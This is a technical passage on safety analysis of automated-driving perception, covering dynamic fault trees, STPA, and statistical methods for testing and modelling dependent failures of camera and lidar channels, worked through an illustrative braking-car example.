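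Sometimes rewording isn't enough, for instance when three or more events interact. Dynamic fault trees then add gates whose output depends on the order of events. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019) describes most of the gates below, and *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) adds the simultaneous-AND gate.

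| Gate | Rule | Possible use for perception |
|---|---|---|
| Priority-AND | The output occurs only if the inputs occur in a set order | The monitor fails, and then fog arrives |
| Simultaneous-AND | The output occurs only if the inputs occur at the same time | One flash of light blinds two cameras |
| Sequence enforcer | Has no output, but rules out impossible orders | A tracker cannot delete a record before creating it |
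| Spare | Activates the next input when the previous one fails; the output occurs when all have failed | A backup network takes over from the main one |
| Functional dependency | A trigger makes other basic events occur | A twisted mount spoils both channels |

Ghadhab and colleagues applied these trees to designs for automated driving and analysed trees with up to 300 elements in minutes. The rules about order also apply to perception, but the calculation doesn't, because its basic events are hardware faults with constant failure rates and a network's persistent miss has no such rate.

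With ordered gates, the analysis lists sequences of events instead of sets, and a set of three events can have six orders. The model-checking tool QuantUM finds the shortest dangerous sequences. Kölbl and Leue explain in *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems* that a sequence can also include an event not occurring, so the tool could represent errors that cancel each other. They leave the non-linear behaviour of neural networks out of their analysis, so an analyst would still have to supply the network's possible errors.

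*Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (Bozzano, 2017) recommends timed failure propagation graphs when the length of a delay matters. Each arrow specifies the shortest and longest delay and the operating modes in which the failure can spread. For the tracker, the arrow from "the network stops detecting" to "the tracker deletes the record" would have a delay of 0.9 seconds.

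### Feedback

Braking changes the next image. Suppose the software uses the point where the pedestrian's feet meet the road to calculate the distance to the pedestrian. The camera is 1.4 m above the ground, so at 25 m the feet appear 3.2 degrees below the horizontal. If braking tips the car's nose down by 1 degree, they appear only 2.2 degrees below the centre of the image. If the software ignores the tilt, it calculates a distance of 36 m.

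At this point the car is still moving at 14.8 m/s, so the controller calculates about 2.4 seconds to collision and releases the brakes. The nose rises, the estimate becomes correct, and the controller brakes again. By then the car has gone about 0.4 seconds without braking and covered about 6 m, when it had only 3.9 m to spare.

A static tree could include "the distance is too high", but it would not show that the car's braking causes the error. Tests on recorded drives can also miss the error, because the recorded car's motion does not depend on the output under test. If the network's errors when it controls the car differ from its errors on recordings, or change after an update to the controller alone, that is a sign of this feedback.

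Process engineers had this problem with ordinary sensors. Ju, Chen and Chang (2004), in *Constructing Fault Trees for Advanced Process Control Systems*, studied a heat exchanger in which a temperature controller sets the target for a faster steam-flow controller. In their analysis, if the flow sensor sticks at a high reading, the flow controller closes the steam valve. The temperature falls, so the temperature controller raises the target until it exceeds the stuck reading. The flow controller then opens the valve fully, and the same failure that caused too little heat now causes too much. Ju and colleagues found that static cause-and-effect diagrams missed such behaviour, and they used simulation to work out the branches of the tree.

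They also point out that feedback can act like partial redundancy, since it corrects many disturbances without duplicate hardware. In the car, too, a good estimate in the next frame can make up for a bad one. A tree drawn for a single moment can therefore overstate some risks and leave out others.

The most direct fix is to remove the feedback. The controller in the running example keeps braking until the car stops, so later estimates cannot release the brakes. An analyst who can't change the controller can make a separate copy of each event for every frame, which removes the loop from the tree but turns 6 events into 96 over 16 frames. Simulating whole drives avoids the copies. Miao and colleagues define safety in terms of whole runs, calling a system safe over a set of environments and starting states if none of the resulting runs enters an unsafe state.

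### Triggers that do not always cause a miss

The original tree assumes that the camera network always misses the person in unfamiliar light (c2). If engineers record 200 encounters in such light and the network misses the person in only 30, the gate is wrong in the other 170. The analyst notices the error when every event in a cut set has occurred and the car has still braked in time.

Bozzano notes that a cut set sometimes also needs a condition in the environment to be sufficient, which an INHIBIT gate can represent. For the car, let n be the event that the network misses this person in this light. The cut set {c2, l1, m} then becomes {c2, n, l1, m}, and {C1, N, W, K} becomes a fifth minimal path set. Evidence that the network works in darkness now counts towards excluding the hazard, whereas before only evidence of familiar light did. Another option is a Bayesian network, which can replace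 a gate's fixed rule with a probability.

Treating c2 as a certain miss is cautious only because that tree is coherent. If an analyst tried to be cautious by assuming that the speed estimate was always 25 per cent too high, the prime implicant {d, s'} could never occur and the hazard would disappear from the analysis.

### Combining the tree with STPA

Andow advised engineers to consider another technique, such as cause-consequence diagrams, when fault trees did not fully fit a system. Nancy Leveson developed a more recent alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* present accidents as a control problem, not just a failure problem. A controller acts on a model of the process it controls, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong. For the braking car, the model is the list of objects from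 the perception network.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) divides the method into three steps. The analyst identifies the accidents to prevent and draws the control structure, then looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and then works out how each could occur. In the braking car, releasing the brakes is unsafe while the pedestrian is still in the path. Asking why the controller might release them leads the analyst to the tilted camera, which a search for failed components would miss because no component failed.

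Advocates of STPA make this their main argument. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), which applied STPA to a fully automated vehicle at the supplier Continental, contrasts the method with fault trees that look for component failures. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) calls the search for causes a "causal analysis" instead of a fault analysis for the same reason. The contrast is less sharp when the fault tree consists of violated assumptions, since these already cover harm that occurs without a broken part. STPA still directs the analyst to interactions between the controller and the road, which are easy to overlook when working down a fault tree gate by gate.

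STPA produces scenarios, not minimal combinations of events. A list of ten scenarios doesn't show which assumptions are enough to exclude the hazard, or whether a second sensor would stop three of the scenarios or all ten. An analyst can get both scenarios and minimal combinations by using STPA to find the events and a fault tree to combine them.

Nuclear engineers have treated unsafe control actions in digital control systems as possible software failures and added them to a fault tree that also contains hardware failures, as described in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021). *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) reports an analysis of a reactor shutdown system that found 196 unsafe control actions. These produced 1,184,652 cut sets, even though the analysis left out sets with more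 than six events. That list is too long to review by hand. A shorter list of thirteen potential common-cause failures in the reactor's protection system was more useful.

For the braking car, the tilted camera adds only one event. Suppose the original two-channel car gets a controller that can release the brakes only if neither channel still calls for braking. Correcting the car's tilt to within 0.2 degrees would keep the distance error at 25 m below 7 per cent. Let p be the event that the software fails to do this. The monitor doesn't check for p, so p joins c1 in the camera channel, and the algebra gives one new minimal cut set, {p, l1}. The STPA scenario showed how the camera channel could release the brakes too soon. The new cut set shows that this leads to a collision only if the lidar network also misses the pedestrian.

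## Testing whether perception channels fail independently

The lidar makes up for the camera's failures only if it detects the people the camera misses. Suppose tests show that each channel persistently misses 1 pedestrian in 100. The probability of the cut set {c1, l1} is then 1 in 10,000 if the channels fail independently, but 1 in 100 if they both miss the same people. Each channel's own miss rate is the same in both cases, so testing the channels separately can't show whether their failures are independent.

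### Why separately built components fail together

Two teams can work without communicating and still build components that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They had in mind safety-critical programs, such as flight control, that several teams write separately from one specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of all the programs such teams might write that would fail on x.

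A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability p, the average of θ. Now choose two programs separately. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and the choice of one has no effect on the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta) = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

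The second step is the definition of variance. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard. In this model, separate development produces independent failures only under that condition.

Suppose 5 per cent of inputs are hard, and components fail on them half the time. On the other 95 per cent they fail 1 per cent of the time. Then

$$p = 0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 3.45\%, \qquad p^2 = 0.12\%$$

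$$P(\text{both fail}) = 0.05 \times 0.5^2 + 0.95 \times 0.01^2 = 1.26\%$$

The true joint failure rate is more than ten times the product of the channels' individual failure rates, and hard inputs account for 99 per cent of the joint failures. For a car, the hard inputs might be people who are crouching or half hidden by a parked van.

Assuming independence can cause a large error even when the failure rate is low, because the error depends on how unevenly failures are spread across inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes at most a tenth of the programs to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under the difficulty model, achieving that rate takes seventeen programs.

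The formula describes an average over many possible pairs of programs. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together. The model is therefore a good reason to expect dependence, but only measurement can show whether the failures of a particular camera network and lidar network are dependent.

### Components with different weaknesses

A camera and a lidar are not two random draws from the same population. Littlewood and Miller extended the difficulty model to components that come from deliberately different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The same derivation then gives

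$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 5 per cent of encounters are still hard for each channel, and each channel fails on half of its hard encounters, but the hard encounters may differ between channels. In every row of this table, each channel alone misses 3.45 per cent of encounters.

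| Encounters that are hard for both channels | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 5% (the same encounters) | 1.26% |
| 1% | 0.30% |
| 0.25% (as many as chance would give) | 0.12% |
| None | 0.06% |

Darkness is hard for a camera but makes little difference to a lidar, so it brings a real car closer to the bottom row. Thick fog and mostly hidden people are hard for both, which brings it closer to the top. A small overlap is enough to lose the benefit. When the two sensors share a fifth of their hard encounters, the joint failure rate is already two and a half times the product of their separate failure rates.

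### Programs written apart

Researchers first tested the independence assumption on ordinary software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. In 1984 the versions ran on a million random test cases.

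Six of the versions never failed, and none failed on as many as 1 per cent of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight versions failed together on two of the cases. Some of the shared errors were geometric. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those possibilities. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those cases.

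Knight and Leveson tested one small application and were cautious about generalizing from it. They said that redundancy might still be worthwhile, but less so than the independence model predicts. They also counted a version as failing if any of 241 outputs was wrong, although only one of those outputs was the launch decision.

Two studies repeated the exercise with AI-written code. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 working versions of the same missile specification, all written by coding agents. These failed together on 429 cases out of a million, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both versions had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs, so changing the programming language often made no difference. A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures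 from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting achieved 43 to 44 per cent of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and the failures overlapped more on edge cases than on ordinary inputs. A second channel can therefore be well worth having even when multiplying the two miss rates gives a badly wrong estimate of how often both channels miss.

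### Networks trained apart

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test*, provide some early evidence for neural networks. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in tiny photographs, and measured the failure correlation ρ, the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables that record whether each network was wrong. Independent failures give a correlation of 0, and networks that are always wrong together give 1. For two networks with the same failure rate p,

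$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

when p is small. If each network fails once in 1,000 inputs, independence gives a joint rate of 1 in a million. A correlation of only 0.01 makes it eleven times higher. At 0.6, the second network removes only about 40 per cent of the first one's failures.

Pairs that shared their training data had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74, averaged over ten runs, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for pairs trained on separate data. A chi-squared test, which compares the observed number of joint failures with the number expected under independence, rejected independence every time. Using a different architecture or different starting weights barely changed the correlation.

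Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how uncertain the two networks were about them. For the images with the least uncertainty, the correlation was close to 1, so when one network made an error, the other almost always did too. For the most uncertain images, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.45. This weakens the case for treating agreement between two confident networks as confirmation.

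Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to remove the dependence by penalising shared errors during training. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by nearly one percentage point. An extreme penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91 to 72 per cent. Giving five networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit worked better, producing an average correlation of about 0.25 without special training. This setup is the closest of these experiments to using separate sensors, but the researchers say that their findings do not apply directly to cameras and lidars. Their networks were also wrong on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of images, whereas a braking system's persistent misses should be rare.

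Their argument about data does apply here. Suppose the goal is to show with 95 per cent confidence that both channels miss the same pedestrian less than once in a million encounters.

| What the engineers try to show | Encounters needed, if all goes well |
|---|---|
| The joint miss rate is below 1 in a million, by direct testing | About 3 million |
| Each channel's miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, with independence assumed | About 3,700 for each channel |
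| The correlation is below 0.001, so that the assumption is justified | About 3 million |

Engineers need far less testing if they may assume that perception channels fail independently, but they lose that saving if they have to prove independence from test data. The correlation between failures is low enough only if joint misses are extremely rare, and showing that requires observing enough encounters for some joint misses to have turned up.

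### A camera and a lidar on the same objects

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compares one camera network with one lidar network on recorded drives from nuScenes, a public dataset. It reports the shares of 187,544 labelled objects that both, one or neither of the networks detected. The paper does not test independence, but the comparison below can be calculated from these shares.

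| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as counted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |

Far objects are harder than near ones for both sensors, so pooling all distances accounts for part of the overall correlation of 0.40. Some dependence remains within every distance band. For pedestrians at all distances, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.31.

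The correlation is lowest within 10 m, but multiplying the channels' miss rates gives the largest relative error there. The counted joint miss rate is 1.8 times the product within 10 m, compared with 1.2 times beyond 50 m. When both channels miss most objects, the product cannot be far wrong, but the same correlation causes a larger relative error as their miss rates fall.

These figures should not go into the braking car's fault tree. They describe single frames, but the hazard requires a miss that lasts for several frames. They also count hidden objects as joint misses, though no network could be expected to detect them. A detection must closely overlap the labelled position, so a pedestrian reported half a metre out of place can count as missed even though the controller would brake. These choices probably raise the number of joint misses. But people usually label such data from the same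 images and scans, so a pedestrian whom neither sensor recorded may have no label and not be counted as a miss.

The effective sample is also smaller than the number of objects, because they come from 6,019 frames and many are the same car or person a moment later. The main results come from only one pair of networks. When Cao and colleagues substituted others, the percentages shifted, though pedestrians remained more likely than cars to be detected by the camera alone. They did not break the results down by weather or light. Still, the counts show that using two different kinds of sensor is not enough reason to assume independence by default.

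### Sixteen frames are not sixteen chances

The same mistake is possible within one channel. In the running example, the camera network has 16 frames in which to detect the pedestrian. If it misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in each frame and the misses are independent between frames, it misses a pedestrian in all 16 with probability 0.1¹⁶, or 10⁻¹⁶, which is too low to be credible. The table shows three patterns of misses, all with the same 10 per cent rate per frame.

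| Pattern of misses | Chance of missing all 16 frames |
|---|---|
| Every frame is independent | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| After a miss, the next frame is also a miss 90% of the time | 2.1% |
| The network never detects 1 pedestrian in 100, and misses the rest in 9.1% of frames, independently | 1.0% |

The third pattern is the difficulty model again, with frames in place of programs and pedestrians in place of inputs. The correlation between any two frames is only 0.09, but the chance of a persistent miss over a run of 16 frames is a hundred trillion times what it would be if frames failed independently. This illustrates Eckhardt and Lee's doubt that a single correlation coefficient could capture how components fail together.

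For their estimates of test data, Gottschalk and colleagues made the rough working assumption that frames are probably highly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre between them, and not much correlated after 10 m. The car in the example covers about 21 m during the 16 frames, so even on this assumption it gets about three separate looks at the pedestrian, which gives 1 in 1,000. If the network cannot recognise this person's posture at all, driving another 10 m may not help.

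One way around the problem is to count every missed frame as hazardous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does this for missed cars inside a region of interest, although a crash in its scenario requires 14 misses. This avoids any assumption about time but counts many harmless misses as hazards.

Dependence over time also means that a test of two channels has to measure the correlation between their persistent misses, which can differ greatly from the correlation in single frames. Suppose that the camera and the lidar always miss the same 1 pedestrian in 200, and that all their other misses are random and independent between channels and between frames. If each channel misses 10 per cent of pedestrians per frame, the correlation between the channels in a single frame is about 0.05. But the random misses almost never last for 16 frames, so nearly all the persistent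 misses involve the same people, and the correlation between persistent misses is close to 1. Both channels persistently miss 0.5 per cent of pedestrians, which is 200 times the product of their separate rates. Conversely, a passing lorry may hide a pedestrian from both sensors for three frames, which makes the channels look dependent in single frames without causing a persistent miss.

### Mobileye's case for separate sensors

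Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, is more optimistic. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone, whose systems the company combines for production. According to Mobileye, this division makes the subsystems more independent, in the sense that the probability of missing a critical object becomes the product of each subsystem's probability of missing it. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* says that validating each subsystem separately can take tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions.

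The physics supports this argument. Rain and low sun degrade a camera's output much more than a radar's, while metal objects that a camera correctly classifies as harmless can cause radar errors. Fog affects both cameras and lidars, but it may cause a camera to miss an object that is there and a lidar to report one that isn't. If only missed objects matter, these errors don't coincide.

Nor does the argument need exact independence. It is enough that

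$$P(\text{both miss}) \le c\;p_A\,p_B$$

for some modest number c. In Cao and colleagues' data, c is 1.8 for objects within 10 m, which looks encouraging. But the camera network missed so many of those objects that c could not have exceeded 5.3 even if every object the lidar missed had been among them. When each channel misses only 1 object in 10,000, c can be as high as 10,000.

Suppose each subsystem misses a critical object once in 10,000 hours. If each hour is treated as one trial and the misses are independent, both subsystems miss together once in 100 million hours. If the lidar and radar share just 1 per cent of the camera's misses, joint misses occur once in a million hours. To show that the shared fraction is as low as 1 in 10,000, the company would need to examine about 30,000 camera misses and find none that the lidar and radar shared. Collecting that many would take 300 million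 hours, as long as testing the joint rate directly.

The argument also requires that the subsystems share nothing outside the sensors that could make them fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that independence holds reasonably well in cases such as the sun blinding a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance. It says the assumption is likely to break down for software faults, such as frozen frames or delays that occur before the sensor data are combined, and for faults that combine bad weather with wear or a shifted sensor. In the braking car, a twisted mount under both sensors could shift them at the same time.

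Mobileye's design is still useful to an analyst because its two subsystems each produce their own list of objects, and these can be compared encounter by encounter. That comparison is impossible with a single network that merges the raw data at the start. The reduction in validation hours is harder to accept, because tens of thousands of hours are enough only if the subsystems are independent, and that much data cannot show that they are.

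### A test procedure

For the braking car, the test has to cover persistent misses by both channels in the same encounters. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Define the failure as the tree does.** A channel fails in an encounter if it misses the pedestrian in all the frames that arrive in time. For the cut set {c1, l1}, use encounters in clear air, familiar light and good calibration. Fog belongs to {w, m}, and including it here would count it twice.
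2. **Record both channels together, before any software combines them.** Keep automatic braking switched off and use dummies or a safety driver. Otherwise a detection by one channel slows the car and changes what the other records.
3. **Sample encounters in proportion to how often they occur on the road.** Label the pedestrians from a source other than the two sensors under test, such as a fixed roadside camera, so that people whom both channels miss are still counted.
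4. **Count four outcomes: both detect, only the camera misses, only the lidar misses, both miss.** Say that in 20,000 encounters the camera channel fails 200 times and the lidar channel 100 times, and that 8 of these failures are joint.
5. **Compare the joint count with the expected one.** Nogueira and colleagues use a formula that works here too. With F₁ and F₂ failures in T encounters, independence predicts F₁F₂/T joint failures, in this case 200 × 100 / 20,000 = 1. An exact test gives a chance of about 1 in 100,000 of seeing 8 or more, so independence is out. The correlation is only 0.05, but the joint rate is eight times the product.
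6. **Report an upper limit as well as a verdict.** Eight joint misses put the joint rate below about 0.07 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If there had been none, the limit would have been 0.015 per cent, still three times the product. A test that fails to reject independence has therefore not established it. Encounters from the same drive resemble each other, so the limits should come from resampling whole drives, which usually makes them wider.
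7. **Inspect every joint miss.** Some will turn out to be labelling errors. If five of the eight involve people crouching beside parked cars, split the sample by posture and repeat the comparison within each group. The analyst can then give the shared condition its own event in the tree. Even so, dependence may remain within the groups, as it did when Gottschalk and colleagues grouped images by uncertainty.
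8. **Provoke the common causes that ordinary driving rarely produces.** Freeze the frames, delay the data, twist the mount, and stage encounters with small dummies in dark clothing. These tests can reveal a dependence that 20,000 ordinary encounters would miss. They do not show how often it occurs, because the engineers chose the conditions.

The result applies only to the versions tested, because retraining either network, or debugging it after the test, can change which people it misses. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the difficulty model to cover testing, which makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Knight and Leveson gave every program a different set of acceptance tests so that a common set would not filter out the shared faults they wanted to measure. The camera and lidar teams can similarly debug on separate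 data and keep the encounters for the joint test out of both datasets.

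## Calculating hazard probability when failures are dependent

An analyst can still calculate the probability of the hazard when the camera and the lidar miss some of the same people. The cut sets stay the same, and the sum of their probabilities is still an upper bound on the probability of the hazard. But the analyst can no longer simply multiply the failure probabilities within each set, and the alternatives differ in how much work and data they need.

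### The braking car in numbers

The probabilities below are per encounter. They are illustrative, and no one measured them.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| c1: the camera network misses this person | 0.01 |
| l1: the lidar network misses this person | 0.01 |
| c2: the light is outside the trained range | 0.05 |
| w: fog or spray blinds both sensors | 0.001 |
| k: the calibration is off | 0.0001 |
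| m: the monitor does not flag degraded input in time | 0.01 |

The second column of the next table shows the product of these probabilities for each of the car's four minimal cut sets. The third column shows the results if failures of c1 and l1 have a correlation of 0.16 and all other failures are independent.

| Minimal cut set | Independent | Correlation 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| {c1, l1} | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.68 × 10⁻³ |
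| {w, m} | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| {c2, l1, m} | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| {k, m} | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sum | 1.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.70 × 10⁻³ |

A correlation of 0.16 between persistent misses raises the hazard probability from about 1 in 8,600 encounters to 1 in 590. That value matches the correlation in the nuScenes counts for objects within 10 m, but those counts describe single frames, so 0.16 is only plausible for persistent misses.

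Without any data on dependence, the analyst can still give a range. The two channels can't both miss a person more often than either one does, so {c1, l1} has a probability of at most 0.01. If the channels never miss the same person, its probability is zero. The total hazard probability therefore lies between 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.01, a range too wide to be much use.

A risk target is usually a rate per hour, so the analyst also needs to know how often such encounters happen. If a car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 hours, a hazard probability of 1.7 × 10⁻³ per encounter becomes a rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

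### Naming the shared cause

The easiest fix is to give the shared cause its own event, as the braking car's tree already does for fog. If each channel had separate fog and monitor events, multiplying their probabilities would give 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻⁵.

Suppose engineers inspect the joint misses and find that most involve people lying on the road. Both teams had labelled their training data under the same instructions, which did not count someone lying down as a pedestrian, so both networks miss every such person. Call this event u and give it a probability of 0.0016. Each channel's remaining misses then have a probability of about 0.0084, and if those are independent,

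$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx 0.0016 + 0.0084^2 \approx 0.0017$$

This is almost the same number as before, but the tree now has a minimal cut set with one member, {u}. The car therefore has a single point of failure that the old tree did not show, and every minimal path set must include the assumption that nobody is lying on the road. If both teams relabel their data and retrain, and the new networks detect people lying down as reliably as anyone else, the total falls to about 9 × 10⁻⁵.

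The repair works this well only when the cause always makes both channels fail. Most shared difficulties only make a miss more likely, and some joint misses have no identifiable cause.

### Adding a common-cause fraction

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with causes they can't name by setting aside a fixed share of failures for them. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, describe the oldest version, Fleming's beta factor, which is still the default in IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. It splits a component's failure rate into independent failures and common-cause events that disable the whole redundant group. The beta factor β is the common-cause share of the total. For two channels that each fail with probability p,

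$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

When p is small, β is nearly the same number as the failure correlation. For the braking car, with p = 0.01:

| β | Both networks miss | Total for the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5% | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 16% | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |

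Lagos and Ávila give generic values of roughly 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values for components that share their environment, design or maintenance. A camera and a lidar on the same car share their environment. Even a value of 1 per cent nearly doubles the calculated hazard probability.

Borrowing a generic β for neural networks is hard to justify, because these values describe engineered equipment such as pumps and valves. In the nuclear field, Liu and Ma (2026), in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, identify common-cause failures and robust reliability estimates as particular challenges for digital control systems. In the experiments described earlier, pairs of image networks had failure correlations of 0.57 to 0.74, far above 10 per cent. The analyst should use a generic β only until a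 joint test has measured the actual value.

A single β also doesn't show which shared feature to remove. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with software in nuclear control systems, describes a method that assigns a separate β to each group of components that share a cause. Suppose the camera and lidar networks have a β of 10 per cent for shared labelling instructions and 6 per cent for a shared software library. A new radar channel, which also misses 1 person in 100, uses the same library but has its own labels. All three channels then miss the same person with a probability of about 0.06 × 0.01, or 6 × 10⁻⁴. The radar reduces the joint miss rate by almost two thirds, but a fourth channel using the same library would hardly reduce it further.

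With three or more channels, data on pairs are not enough to calculate how often all the channels fail together. Lagos and Ávila compared several common-cause models with the same pairwise beta factor. In one, a common-cause event disables every component. In another, each shock disables each working component independently with a fixed probability. If the pairwise beta is 5 per cent and every failure in the second model comes from a shock, 1 in 20 of a channel's failures also disables two other given channels under the first model, compared with 1 in 400 under the second. Tests on pairs can't distinguish the two models. In the 30-component systems they studied, the average number of components lost in the first failure event ranged from 1.05 to 1.91 at a beta of 5 per cent, and from 1.94 to 15 at 50 per cent.

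The correlation formula has the same gap. Gottschalk and colleagues extended it to three networks. They found that if failures of the first two networks have a correlation of 0.01, and joint failures of those two have a correlation of 0.01 with failures of the third, all three fail together with a probability of about 0.001p. The beta-factor model with β = 0.01 gives 0.01p, ten times as much.

More detailed models address this by recording how many components each event disables. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current handbook for its risk analysts, covers the beta factor and two such models, the multiple Greek letter model and the alpha-factor model. The alpha factors are the shares of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026)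 examines a version that also accounts for the causes of the failures. For a car with three channels, the analyst would need encounters in which engineers recorded all three channels together.

### Conditioning on the circumstance

A fixed fraction treats every encounter alike, although the danger may be concentrated in a few. Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, use the fact that two events which depend on each other only through a third become independent once the state of the third is known. If h is the shared circumstance and h′ its absence,

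$$P(c_1 l_1) = P(h)\,P(c_1 \mid h)\,P(l_1 \mid h) + P(h')\,P(c_1 \mid h')\,P(l_1 \mid h')$$

Let h be "the person is crouching", which is true of 1 per cent of the pedestrians. Each network misses 40 per cent of people who crouch and 0.6 per cent of everyone else, which comes to about 1 per cent overall. Then

$$P(c_1 l_1) = 0.01 \times 0.4^2 + 0.99 \times 0.006^2 \approx 0.0016$$

The correlation is again about 0.16, and this time the analyst can see where it comes from. Crouching people account for 98 per cent of the joint misses.

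The breakdown is also easier to apply to another place. In a town where 2 per cent of pedestrians crouch, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.0032. An analyst who kept the correlation of 0.16 and updated only the two miss rates would get 0.0024, which is a quarter too low.

Dependence from other causes remains, so the analyst may need a finer division and more test encounters for each part of it.

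The monitor needs the same treatment, which is easy to overlook because it isn't a perception channel. Its failure probability of 0.01 is an average over several kinds of degraded input, but {w, m} requires the probability that it fails in fog. If the monitor misses 20 per cent of dangerous fogs, that set contributes 0.001 × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, more than the total for all sets under independence. Similarly, {k, m} requires the monitor's failure probability with a twisted mount, and {c2, l1, m} requires it in darkness.

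Engineers may not know the circumstance but have counts from a joint test of how often both channels fail, only one does, or neither does. Tolo and Andrews put such joint probabilities directly into the binary decision diagram. They trace every path to the top event, multiply the probabilities of the independent events on the path, and use a joint probability for each group of dependent ones. For the braking car with a correlation of 0.16, the four joint probabilities are 0.0017 for a miss by both networks, 0.0083 for a miss by the camera network alone, 0.0083 for a miss by the lidar network alone, and 0.9817 for neither. The calculation gives 1.70 × 10⁻³, the same as the sum of the cut set probabilities. Where no counts exist, Tolo and Andrews obtain the joint probabilities from a separate small model of the dependent components, whose accuracy depends on how well engineers understand the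 components' effects on each other.

### Drawing a Bayesian network

Conditioning by hand becomes unwieldy when several circumstances affect each other. A Bayesian network organises the calculation. It is a diagram of variables connected by arrows that form no loops, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it.

Any fault tree can be converted into a Bayesian network. Dai and Kantarci (2025) give the rules in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Each basic event becomes a variable with its own probability, and each gate becomes a table of zeros and ones. They converted a tree for vehicle collisions and calculated a collision probability of 0.001 from both versions. The matching results confirm the conversion, but they also show that conversion alone doesn't account for dependence. To model it, the analyst has to add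 arrows between the causes or change the zeros and ones in the gate tables.

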